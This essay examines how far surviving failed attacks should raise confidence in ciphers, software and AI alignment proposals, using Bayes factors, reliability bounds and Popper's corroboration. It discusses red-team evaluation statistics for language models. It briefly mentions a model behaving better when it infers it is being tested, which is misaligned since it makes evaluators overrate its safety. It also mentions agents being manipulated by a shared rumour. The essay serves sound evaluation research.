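# How much surviving failed attacks should raise confidence in a safety proposal

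## What it means for a proposal to survive attack

In cryptography and software security, people often trust a design because others have tried to defeat it and failed. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers are secure, but banks use them because specialists have attacked them for decades with little success. AI safety researchers use the same reasoning when they argue about whether a plan for controlling advanced AI would work. Failed attacks are a reasonable basis for some confidence, but how much depends on who attacked the design, how hard they tried and exactly what the designer had claimed.

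An alignment proposal is a method for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended, or accept correction from them. It might be a training procedure, or a rule for how the system treats a shutdown command, together with a claim such as "a system trained this way will not resist shutdown". Suppose an AI researcher posts an alignment proposal on a public forum and asks for criticism. In the same month, a cryptographer publishes the full specification of a new cipher and invites anyone to attack it. Five years later, nobody has broken either one. Is that equally reassuring in both cases?

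The five years alone don't show how hard anyone tried to break the cipher or the proposal in the forum post. Doctoral students who could have built their reputations by breaking the cipher may have spent those years attacking it, while the forum post drew a dozen comments in its first week and none after that. It's also possible that nobody read the cipher and people attacked the post constantly. To compare the two cases, we need to know what happened during those years, and describing that requires defining a few terms.

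### Flaws, breaks and records

A proposal is a design or plan together with a stated claim about what it prevents or guarantees, so whether an attack refutes it depends on the claim as well as the design. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001, is part of the encryption in nearly every web browser. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) reports that an attack on the cipher itself takes about 2^128 trial encryptions, a 39-digit number, at the shortest key length. But an attacker who can measure how long a careless implementation takes to fetch data from memory can recover the key in minutes. This timing attack doesn't refute a claim about the mathematics of AES, but it may refute the claim that a particular device running AES keeps its key secret.

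A flaw is a fact about a proposal that makes its claim false, whether or not anyone has found it. A break is an accepted demonstration that a proposal has a flaw. A flaw can exist for years before there is a break. In 2018 Google released a version of Android with an image editor that let people crop pictures, such as a photograph of a credit card, before sharing them. In 2023 security researchers found that the editor only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives this as an example of a requirement that people recognise only after it has failed. On his account, the flaw existed for five years before anyone published a break.

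A proposal's survival record is the set of attacks it has withstood, including who made them, how hard they tried and for how long. Its attacker pool is everyone who has tried to break it, described by number, skill, variety and incentive. Ordinary use adds little to a survival record because ordinary users aren't trying to break anything. People who crop photos, for example, aren't trying to recover the parts they cut out.

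AES has a much richer record than a forum post with no replies, partly because attackers who fail to break the full cipher can still publish attacks on shortened versions. The full cipher repeats one scrambling step, a "round", ten times at the shortest key length, and the shortened versions use fewer rounds. When NIST chose the design in 2000, the best attacks covered six or seven of the ten. Mouha found that after two decades of further publications the best attacks still stopped at seven, leaving aside a family of methods that are only slightly faster than trying every key. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a new attack, also on seven rounds, which its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thought the failure to find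 anything stronger was perhaps the more significant result.

Cryptography and alignment also differ in what can count as a break. A cryptographer can often produce the secret key, and if an attack needs too much computation to run, colleagues can still check the count of its steps. The critic of an alignment proposal often has to describe how a system nobody has built would misbehave in circumstances nobody can yet create, and the author can reply that it would not behave like that. Researchers can test some proposals on current models, but the claim usually extends to more capable ones. So an alignment proposal may remain unbroken partly because people cannot agree on whether an attack has succeeded.

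### Three claims that survival might support

Someone who says a design "has held up" may mean that it has no flaws. They may instead mean that attackers of a stated strength, such as a university team with a year to spend or anyone limited to known techniques, cannot find a flaw. Or they may mean that nobody will find one before a stated date, which is often all a buyer needs. The same record can be good evidence for one of these claims and bad evidence for another.

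For about ten years after AES appeared, nobody had an attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key that was faster than trying every key. Then *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented a method, based on a new technique, that recovers the key in 2^126.1 steps. That is less than four times faster than trying all 2^128 keys, and nobody can carry it out, so AES users lost nothing in practice. But it showed that the claim that no faster attack exists had always been false. The ten years without an attack were decent evidence that cryptographers could not find a shortcut with the techniques they then had, but much weaker evidence that no shortcut existed.

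A record without a breach can also support a prediction about when a system will be broken while providing almost no evidence of its strength. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, mentions that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Given that record, nobody will probably get into the account next year. But there are only about 309 million such passwords, and an attacker able to try them all would find the right one. Most likely, the account stayed safe for fifteen years because no such attacker tried.

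The reverse happens with AES. Its record is strong evidence that it resists attackers with present-day computers and known methods, but a claim that it will hold until 2060 needs a forecast of what attackers will have by then. Mouha assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months, which effectively shortens a cipher's key by two bits every three years, and notes that a quantum computer could in principle halve the effective length. A list of past failed attacks doesn't contain that information or show when a new kind of attacker will arrive. The same Anthropic work produced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. By Aumasson's account, it lowers the estimated security of one version, HAWK-512, from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, which reduces the computation an attack needs by a factor of about a million, though the attack is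 still impractical.

A proof can sometimes establish that no flaw exists. The one-time pad combines a message with a random key that is at least as long as the message and never reused. It is a theorem that even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the contents, so a record of failed attacks would add nothing. But the theorem holds only under its conditions, and real systems often fail to meet them. Böhme recounts the case of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof that it keeps information confidential. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing, appeared four years after that proof, which had not covered timing. After a proof, the doubt that remains is therefore about the assumptions rather than the design, and people test the assumptions mostly by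 attacking them.

Outside such cases, one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but, as Herley stresses, no observation shows that it is secure. A system without known flaws may still have some that nobody has found. Herley also points out that adding a date can make a claim falsifiable. The prediction that someone will guess a password "eventually" can never turn out wrong, however many years pass without it happening, but it can if "eventually" is replaced with "before January 2030".

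### Why failed attacks count at all

Most security claims are claims that something does not exist. The designer of a cipher claims that no method can recover the key with a feasible amount of computation. Nobody can check this case by case, because nobody has a list of all possible methods. According to a Rutgers University course guide, the security of a practical cipher depends on a key too long to find by exhaustive search and on the absence of any shortcut. Anyone can calculate how long the search would take, but the absence of a shortcut "can never be proved", which the guide gives as the reason for publishing algorithms. The remaining option is to have capable people look for a shortcut and see whether they find one.

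How much a failed attack counts as evidence depends a good deal on who made it. Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone, amateur or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law. Charles Babbage had made a version of the observation in 1864, but in *Schneier's Law*, Schneier wanted to stress that people then treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable. That failure is hardly evidence at all, because a designer has already blocked every attack that came to mind, so his own attempts would fail whether the cipher was good or bad. A reader's comment beneath the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student he invented a scheme he thought even intelligence agencies could not crack, and years later he found it in textbooks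 as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking.

Hiring an outsider to attack a proposal helps, though less than one might hope. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes an untrained client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day and the second in two days, then broke the third as well. The fourth withstood the forty hours of analysis that the contract paid for, which satisfied the client. Schneier thought him in a way worse off than before, since he now had a cipher without obvious flaws and a written report to show customers. The fourth version was presumably better than the first, but only one firm had tested it, for one working week, and the three earlier breaks were evidence about how often this designer got things right.

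A designer who wants more attackers than a client can pay for has to show the design to strangers, which can seem to help the enemy. The standard answer to this worry is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. As Petitcolas (2023) defines it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public. Enemies capture equipment and bribe clerks, and an army can replace a stolen key the same day but cannot so easily replace a method of encryption. The principle doesn't require publication, only a design that would survive it. But once a designer has assumed that the enemy knows the method, secrecy adds little protection, and publication brings in people who will report what they find. Kerckhoffs himself published criticisms of the ciphers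 of his day, and Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, quote his defence that he was "not acting like a bad citizen" in exposing weaknesses that a foreign enemy might exploit.

Publishing a proposal does not ensure that anyone will attack it. Schneier, who received about two new ciphers from amateurs every week, explained that hardly any expert would read them because cryptographers choose targets that will give them a publishable result. They attack designs that come from respected colleagues, appear in the academic literature, or are used in large public systems. A cipher that an unknown person posts to an internet newsgroup gets almost no attention from them, so it can stay unbroken for years because nobody has tried to break it. An alignment proposal posted on a forum can go unrefuted for the same reason.

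### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives a way of stating how much a survival record is worth. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule in odds form is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

and for a survival record

Bayes factor = probability of this survival if the proposal is sound ÷ probability of this survival if it is flawed.

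Alan Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper on codebreaking that stayed secret for decades. He based nearly everything else in the paper on this principle.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five new ciphers is sound and that a group of attackers would find the flaw in three out of four flawed ones. Of 100 new ciphers, all 20 sound ones survive, and so do 20 of the 80 flawed ones. Half of the 40 survivors are sound, so surviving the attacks raises the probability that a cipher is sound from 20% to 50%. In odds form, the prior odds of 1 to 4 are multiplied by a Bayes factor of 1 ÷ ¼ = 4, which gives 1 to 1.

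Suppose the alignment proposal on the forum has the same starting odds, but its readers would notice the flaw in only one flawed proposal out of ten. Of 100 such proposals, 20 are sound and survive, and 72 are flawed and also survive. The Bayes factor is about 1.1, so survival raises the probability of soundness from 20% to a little under 22%. Both proposals are unbroken after five years, and nearly all of the difference in how much confidence they gain comes from the detection probability, the chance that these particular attackers would have found a flaw if there was one.

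The starting odds are just as hard to estimate. Schneier, who had seen a great many amateur ciphers, called the odds of one being secure "slim". In the essay *Security Mindset*, a security tester with more than twenty years of experience guesses that only a few non-trivial programs could go a year without a payout if million-dollar rewards were offered for flaws. These are impressions, but they come from people who watched many designs fail. The tester expects that alignment researchers will not get several real failures of each kind to learn from, and without those a starting figure for alignment proposals is closer to a guess.

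Turing calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that a pattern in three intercepted messages was a rule of the cipher, but he called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because he had considered only two explanations, a fixed rule and pure chance. There were others, including some that nobody had yet suggested. We would make the same mistake if we assumed that an unbroken proposal must either be sound or have been very lucky against good attackers. The attackers may have shared a blind spot, someone may have found the flaw and kept quiet, or nobody competent may have looked. Each of these possibilities makes a flawed proposal more likely to survive, which brings the Bayes factor closer to 1. If it reaches 1, even five years without a break are no evidence that the proposal is sound.

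## How to calculate what a failed attack is worth

Write d for an attacker's detection probability, and assume for now that a sound proposal survives every attack, since it has no flaw to find. A single attacker then fails with probability 1 against a sound proposal and with probability 1 − d against a flawed one, so

Bayes factor of one failed attack = 1 ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 10%, as it is for the readers of the forum post, the factor is only about 1.1. For an expert who would find nine out of ten flaws, the factor is 10, so her failure to find one raises a 20% chance that the proposal is sound to about 71%.

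### Many attackers who fail independently

Suppose n people attack the proposal and all of them fail. If they are independent, then among flawed proposals one attacker's failure makes the next attacker's failure no more likely. The chance that all of them miss the flaw is then 1 − d multiplied by itself n times, so

Bayes factor of n failed attacks = 1 ÷ (1 − d)^n

Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and 50 attackers examine each proposal, each with a 10% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. All 20 sound proposals survive, but only about 0.5% of the flawed ones do, which is an average of less than half a proposal out of 80. Surviving all 50 attacks therefore gives a Bayes factor of about 194 in favor of soundness and raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 20% to about 98%.

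In this calculation, a crowd of moderately good critics can replace an expert. If twenty-two attackers each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, their combined failure is worth about as much as the failure of one expert who finds nine flaws out of ten. This depends entirely on the assumption that the attackers succeed or fail independently.

### Flaws that nobody in the pool can see

Attackers often have the same training and read the same papers, so they can share a blind spot, a kind of flaw they would all miss. Suppose 30% of flawed proposals have a flaw of this kind, and each attack still has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in the others. Then 24 of the 80 flawed proposals survive any number of attacks. After 50 failed attacks, 20 sound proposals and a little over 24 flawed ones remain, so a surviving proposal has about a 45% chance of being sound, compared with 98% if attackers had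 no shared blind spot.

| Failed attacks | Probability of soundness if attackers are independent | If 30% of flawed proposals have an invisible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 21% |
| 10 | 42% | 31% |
| 20 | 67% | 39% |
| 50 | 98% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 45% |

Writing b for the share of flawed proposals that the whole pool would miss, the formula becomes

Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n)

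As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the Bayes factor approaches 1 ÷ b. With b at 30%, the factor can never exceed 3.33. Only a small part of the fall from 98% to 45% comes from the lower average detection probability, which is now 7%, because fifty independent attackers with a 7% chance each would still raise the probability to about 90%.

The ceiling also limits how confident someone can become without assuming that the blind spot is small. Going from 20% to 95% takes a Bayes factor of 76, which is impossible unless the blind spot (b) covers less than about 1.3% of flawed proposals. It's hard to see how anyone could know that about a new field. Nobody can estimate b by counting failed attacks, because after enough of them the record looks the same whether b is 1% or 30%.

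The Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers shows the same effect with real figures. Encryption software often needs a prime number and uses this test to check candidates. Each round wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four, so after 64 rounds the chance of a wrong pass should be at most 2^−128. But a memory error could change one bit of the program so that it accepts everything. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) estimates the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 over a month, which is more than 2^80 times larger than the 2^−128 bound. Rounds beyond about the twenty-first hardly help, because by then the possible memory error accounts for most of the remaining risk. Error-correcting memory does help, because it deals with the failure that all the rounds have in common.

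Gunn and colleagues also found cases where more agreement lowers confidence. In their model of a police line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time if the line-up is properly run, but picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, if it is badly run. If one line-up in a hundred is badly run, confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. In the simple model of attacks, sound proposals always survive, so further failed attacks never lower confidence. A similar effect can appear, though, when attackers normally publish partial results. If a cipher, unlike AES, has no published attacks even on its shortened versions, the most likely explanation may be that nobody studied it.

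Attackers' failures can be correlated even if the attackers share no training, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 19% chance of detection by each attacker, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The average is still 10% and every flaw can be found, but after 50 failures the probability of soundness is again about 45%, because 50 attackers would miss most of the hard flaws. More attackers would eventually help in this case, but it takes about 500 to get back to 98%. Philosophers of science use a similar difficulty variable in the "no-alternatives argument", which reasons from scientists' failure to find a rival theory.

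Software engineers tried to get independence by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that this made systems more reliable, but much less so than independence would imply. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for everyone. One version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

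Confidence in the proposal that survived 50 attacks is 45%, and 50 more failed attacks by the same kind of attacker would add less than half a percentage point. Ten people from another field, each with a 10% chance of finding the flaws that the original pool cannot see, would raise confidence to about 70% if they also failed. So once a pool is fairly large, adding a different kind of attacker can raise confidence much more than adding more of the same kind. This assumes that the newcomers can see flaws the original pool can't, which working in another field doesn't guarantee.

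Fifty AI critics who read the same summary of a proposal may also provide little more evidence than one, because they can give different explanations that rely on the same unverified connection. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read a shared feed of information, and their acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case.

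### What a clean red-team result is worth

Red-teaming an AI model, which means trying to make it misbehave before release, is similar to attacking a safety proposal. Companies often send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The claim being tested is usually about a rate, for example that the model complies with fewer than one such request in a thousand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence zero harmful answers provide.

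The simplest thing to calculate from a run of failed attacks is an upper limit on how often the model complies. If it complies with a share p of requests, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n requests is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one harmful answer. This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular complication.

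AdvBench, a widely used public list, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if none of them draws a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That might be good enough for mildly rude answers, but it is weak evidence about requests for help with a weapon, where one answer in ten thousand could matter.

The limit also isn't the probability that the model is safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as a cautious estimate of the harm rate may backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything known beforehand and the full range of remaining uncertainty.

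We need two hypotheses to calculate how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares an "elevated" harm rate with an "acceptable" one half as large. Her likelihood ratio divides the probability of the result under elevated risk by its probability under acceptable risk, so it is the inverse of the Bayes factor used here. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, or a Bayes factor of about 1.3 in favour of the safer hypothesis. That raises a 50% probability that the safer hypothesis is true to about 56%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a factor of 13.7, which raises it from 50% to 93%. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the factor is 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

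She also calculates how much evidence a decision needs. A regulator who starts at even odds, and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a Bayes factor of 100. Reaching that factor takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

A single harmful answer doesn't always count against a model. With 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful answers if the rate were 1% and two or three if it were 0.5%. Seeing exactly one is therefore evidence for the lower rate, although seeing none would be stronger evidence. But if the developer had claimed that the model never gives harmful answers, one would refute the claim.

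Kaur's method also covers attackers who adapt. Let q1 be the chance that a procedure gets harmful output from a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent failures,

Bayes factor = ((1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1))^n

The formula for attacks on a proposal is the special case where q0 is zero and q1 is d. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list needs about 4,400 clean prompts to match that, so a skilled attacker's failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean result on a long list.

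An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run only one trial, because the prompts depend on each other. If the expert misunderstood the model at the start, all hundred may fail for that reason. A second trial requires a different person, or the same procedure with a new random seed, to start from scratch. Prompts in fixed lists are also dependent, though less so, because their writers often produce many from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

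A high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack's failure informative. If a campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, it fails against 10% of each, so its failure has a Bayes factor of 1. Similarly, if a forum critic can produce a persuasive objection to nearly every alignment proposal, sound or not, we learn nothing about a proposal when he fails to produce one. A critic who convinces people less often, but mostly when the proposal is flawed, is much more useful.

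Kaur acknowledges limits to this calculation. The mathematics is elementary and decades old, and she had to assume the harm rates because published figures are sparse. Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, which may not resemble the model under test, and measuring q0 is harder still. If a model behaves better when it infers that someone is testing it, the measured q1 will be too high and the clean result will look like stronger evidence than it is. She also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms with less effort than her bounds imply.

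### Forecasts from failure-free time

A bank that wants a cipher to last until 2035 cares when it will be broken. The probability that the cipher is sound is only part of that forecast, because a flawed cipher may easily last nine years. Forecasters usually extrapolate from the time already passed without a failure.

The oldest method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance p of passing without a successful attack, and that before seeing any evidence we consider all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n such years in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

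To see why, suppose we pick p at random between 0 and 1, then pick another random number for each year and call the year clean if its number is below p. The first five years are all clean if p is the largest of six random numbers, which has a 1 in 6 chance. The first six are all clean if p is the largest of seven, which has a 1 in 7 chance. Given five clean years, the chance that the sixth is clean is therefore 1/7 ÷ 1/6 = 6/7, or about 86%. The chance that the next six years are all clean is only 50%.

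Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to methods of building software. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, the formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success. They think this is probably optimistic, because the new system may not resemble the old ones. The same doubt applies to an alignment technique that has worked on several generations of models.

A similar result holds for continuous running time. If a system has run for a time T without failing, and the observer initially considers all failure rates equally likely, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is T ÷ (T + t). After five years without failure, there is a 50% chance of five more and a 14% chance of thirty more. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. For the record alone to justify even odds of a billion more hours without failure, engineers would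 first have to watch the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is really that ignorant beforehand. But if we start from a realistic prior belief instead, the conclusion depends mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, engineers test a system for a thousand hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. To end at 50%, they must already have been at about 46% before the test, so the thousand hours add only about four percentage points.

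Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic argument still held. Faster computers could simulate far more hours of running, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. This is the blind-spot ceiling again, because after enough testing the remaining doubt is whether all the tests are wrong in the same way.

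These forecasts all approach zero over long periods because they assign no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) include that possibility in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. The chance of surviving any period is then the probability that the program has no fault plus the probability that it has one but survives anyway, so it can't be lower than the probability of no fault. For an aircraft type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime, showing that the software fails once in a million flights would leave only a 2.7% chance of no failure, whereas a 90% chance that the software has no dangerous fault would mean at least a 90% chance of no failure.

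That makes the probability of soundness much more valuable for long forecasts than a low failure rate, but it's also harder to establish. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability above 90% could be plausible for a very simple, intensively checked program or for a narrow claim backed by a proof. A general claim that a future AI system will accept correction is broader and more complex than either of these.

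Another approach avoids assuming anything about how failure rates are distributed and looks for the worst case. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, start from the number of faults, N, that a program contains before use. A fault that would cause λ failures a year survives T years undetected with probability e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718, so on average it contributes λe^(−λT) to the later failure rate. If λ is large, the fault has almost certainly come to light already. If λ is small, the fault may still be there but rarely matters. The worst value lies in between, at λ = 1/T, and gives 1 ÷ (eT). For N faults, the average failure rate after time T is therefore at most

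N ÷ (eT)

For one fault and five years, the bound is about 0.07 failures a year. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) converts the bound into a chance of survival. A program that started with one fault has at least a 75% chance of surviving another period as long as the first, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. If there was a 10% chance of a fault to begin with, the chance of survival is at least 97.5%, and it never falls below 90% however long the period. But the method needs an estimate of N, and anyone who could count the flaws in an alignment proposal would have little need for the bound.

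The bound can also understate the failure rate of an unbroken proposal, because it is a prediction made before use and averages over programs whose fault was found and repaired. In the worst case for a single fault, 63% of programs lose the fault during the test and never fail again, while the other 37% keep it and fail at a rate of 1/T. If a cipher certainly had one flaw and nobody has found it, the cipher is in the 37%, so its failure rate is 1/T, almost three times the average that the bound gives.

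For large programs, what happens is close to the worst case. Edward Adams of IBM found that the failure rate of its mainframe operating systems fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of testing. This was puzzling because the chance that any single bug survives testing falls exponentially, which is much faster. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explained why in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. Some bugs in a large program show up much more often than others. Testing quickly removes the frequent ones, but after t tests there are still bugs that show up about once in t tests, and these now cause most of the failures. When those are gone, rarer bugs cause most of them. The sum of many exponential curves of different steepness is close to k/t, where k depends on the program and the range of the testing.

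To halve the failure rate, then, testers have to double the total amount of testing, and in practice they can need even more. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time to the next failure less than four times as long. Adams's data suggest that in some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

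Brady and colleagues add, from their own experience of software development, that when one team tests a program until failures become rare and then passes it on, the next tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. The first team's falling failure rate reflected only the parts of the program it was exercising. Twice as much testing by the same people might have halved that rate again without exposing the bugs the next tester found.

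### Attackers who choose where to look

These forecasts assume that failures are accidents: inputs arrive more or less at random, in an unchanging pattern, and a fault causes trouble in proportion to how often ordinary use triggers it. An intelligent attacker breaks each of these assumptions, which can make a survival record either weaker or stronger evidence.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly leaves a secret 20-character master password in a program. Ordinary users would not type it by chance in the lifetime of the universe, so the failure rate is practically zero, and the fault would count as harmless under Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. But someone who reads the code could find the password in an afternoon and then use it every time. Rare faults like this one contribute little to accidental failure, but they may be the only faults left that are useful to an attacker.

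The rule of three has the same weakness. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in actual use unless something links the two sets of requests. A model could fail only on a kind of request that the test never includes and that attackers send often. Engineers can correct for the difference between the test and actual use when they know what it is. Bishop and Povyakalo give a method in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. When an attacker chooses the requests, the difference depends on what he has discovered, which the engineers usually don't know.

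But because attackers can choose what to try, an honest attacker's failure is more informative than random testing. If someone reads the code for an afternoon and finds no master password, that is stronger evidence that none exists than a billion ordinary logins. Ten independent attackers, each with a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, would together find about 65% of flaws, because their searches partly overlap. If they each thoroughly searched a separate tenth of the possibilities, they would find all of them. So coordinated attackers can find more flaws than the independence formula gives, at least in places where somebody thought to look.

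The 1/t law holds only if the pattern of testing stays the same, but attackers learn. A failed attack on a full cipher can produce a method that works on seven rounds and that someone else improves. Like the new tester in Brady and colleagues' account, a new technique, such as the one behind the biclique attack on AES, can make the chance of a break jump after years of decline.

Reliability models also assume that everyone sees a failure when it happens. An attacker who finds a flaw may sell it or keep it for later use, leaving the proposal looking unbroken. The Bayes factor therefore depends on the chance that an attacker both finds the flaw and reports it. If only half of the 50 independent attackers would report a flaw, d drops from 10% to 5%, and the probability of soundness after all 50 report nothing falls from 98% to about 76%.

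Using calendar time as the measure is the most doubtful assumption, since a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed replacing time with effort, which would include the attackers' money and skill as well as their hours. Effort can account for an attacker who studies a copy of the system elsewhere before touching the real one, and for a bribe, which takes no time but is more likely to work if it is larger. Littlewood and colleagues called the idea tentative, and effort is difficult to measure on a single scale.

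A forecast of how long a system will survive depends on how much effort it can withstand and how fast attackers will spend that effort. Littlewood and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Suppose attackers have put 20 expert-years into a cipher over five years without breaking it. If we replace time with effort in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the cipher has an even chance of withstanding another 20 expert-years. At the old pace, attackers would take five more years to do that much work. If AI systems let them do the equivalent in six months, the cipher has an even chance of being broken within those six months.

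## What philosophers of science say about passing tests

The calculations so far rely on the assumption that a failed attack can make a proposal more likely to be sound, which not all philosophers of science accept. Scientists, like cryptographers, try to refute claims they cannot prove, and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about what a theory gains when those attempts fail.

### Popper's idea of corroboration

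Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argued that a theory gains no probability by passing tests. He started from the asymmetry that Herley stresses in security claims: one white crow refutes the claim that all crows are black, but no number of black crows can prove it. Since scientists can't prove their theories, Popper thought they should report how well each theory has stood up to tests so far. He called this a theory's corroboration and attached a date to it, because a theory that has passed every test so far may still fail a later one.

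A theory earns corroboration by surviving severe tests, and a few of these count for more than many easy ones. Remaining unrefuted isn't enough, because anyone can invent any number of theories that fit everything observed so far. People have presumably seen black crows far more often than physicists have measured the electron's charge, but Popper considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge better corroborated than the claim about crows. Millikan gave a precise number, so a measurement could easily have proved him wrong. Palm readers get no such credit for correct predictions, because they word their predictions so cautiously that almost any outcome would fit.

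In the 1950s Popper put this into a formula. Let P(e|h) be the probability of a test result e if hypothesis h is true, and P(e) the probability of the same result on background knowledge, without assuming h. A good test is one whose result is nearly certain if h is true and very unlikely otherwise. The degree of corroboration is

C = (P(e|h) − P(e)) ÷ (P(e|h) + P(e) − P(e and h))

Suppose h is the claim that a proposal is sound, with a starting probability of 20%, and e is the failure of an attack. A sound proposal always survives, so P(e|h) is 1. Forum readers who would find one flaw in ten had a 92% chance of failing, which is P(e), so their failure gives a corroboration of only 0.05. For an expert who would find nine flaws in ten, P(e) is 28%, so her failure gives 0.67. With a starting probability of 20%, the failure of an attack can give at most 0.8.

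Popper's formula gives a universal law that has passed n severe tests a degree of corroboration of n ÷ (n + 2), which is 0.33 after one test, 0.71 after five and 0.96 after fifty. He used Laplace's assumption that the chance of n successes in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 1), and he took the law's starting probability to be zero. The figures resemble Laplace's forecasts, but they are not probabilities. Popper thought that the probability of a universal law in an infinite universe remains zero whatever tests it passes. He also thought that later tests add little unless they come from a new field of application. This agrees with the earlier calculation in which ten outsiders added much more confidence than fifty further attackers of the same kind.

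Popper insisted that the formula measures corroboration only if the evidence e reports sincere attempts to overthrow the hypothesis. He thought nobody could express this condition mathematically. If we collect favourable results instead, he wrote, "we shall simply deceive ourselves". But sincerity isn't enough, because the amateur in Schneier's law may try very hard to break his own cipher and still be likely to fail even if the cipher is weak.

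### Why Popper denied that corroboration is a probability

The claim that no university team or intelligence agency can break a cipher can never be more probable than the claim that no university team can break it, whatever the evidence, because the broader claim is true only if the narrower one is. But the broader claim could be refuted in more ways, so it can pass harder tests. Popper concluded that seeking highly corroborated claims conflicts with seeking highly probable ones. Someone who wanted only high probability should claim as little as possible, and a statement with no factual content would be the most probable.

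An author can also make a safety claim more probable without improving the training, by changing "a system trained this way will not resist shutdown" to "a system trained this way will usually not resist shutdown." If critics then fail to refute the claim, that may be because it became too weak to attack.

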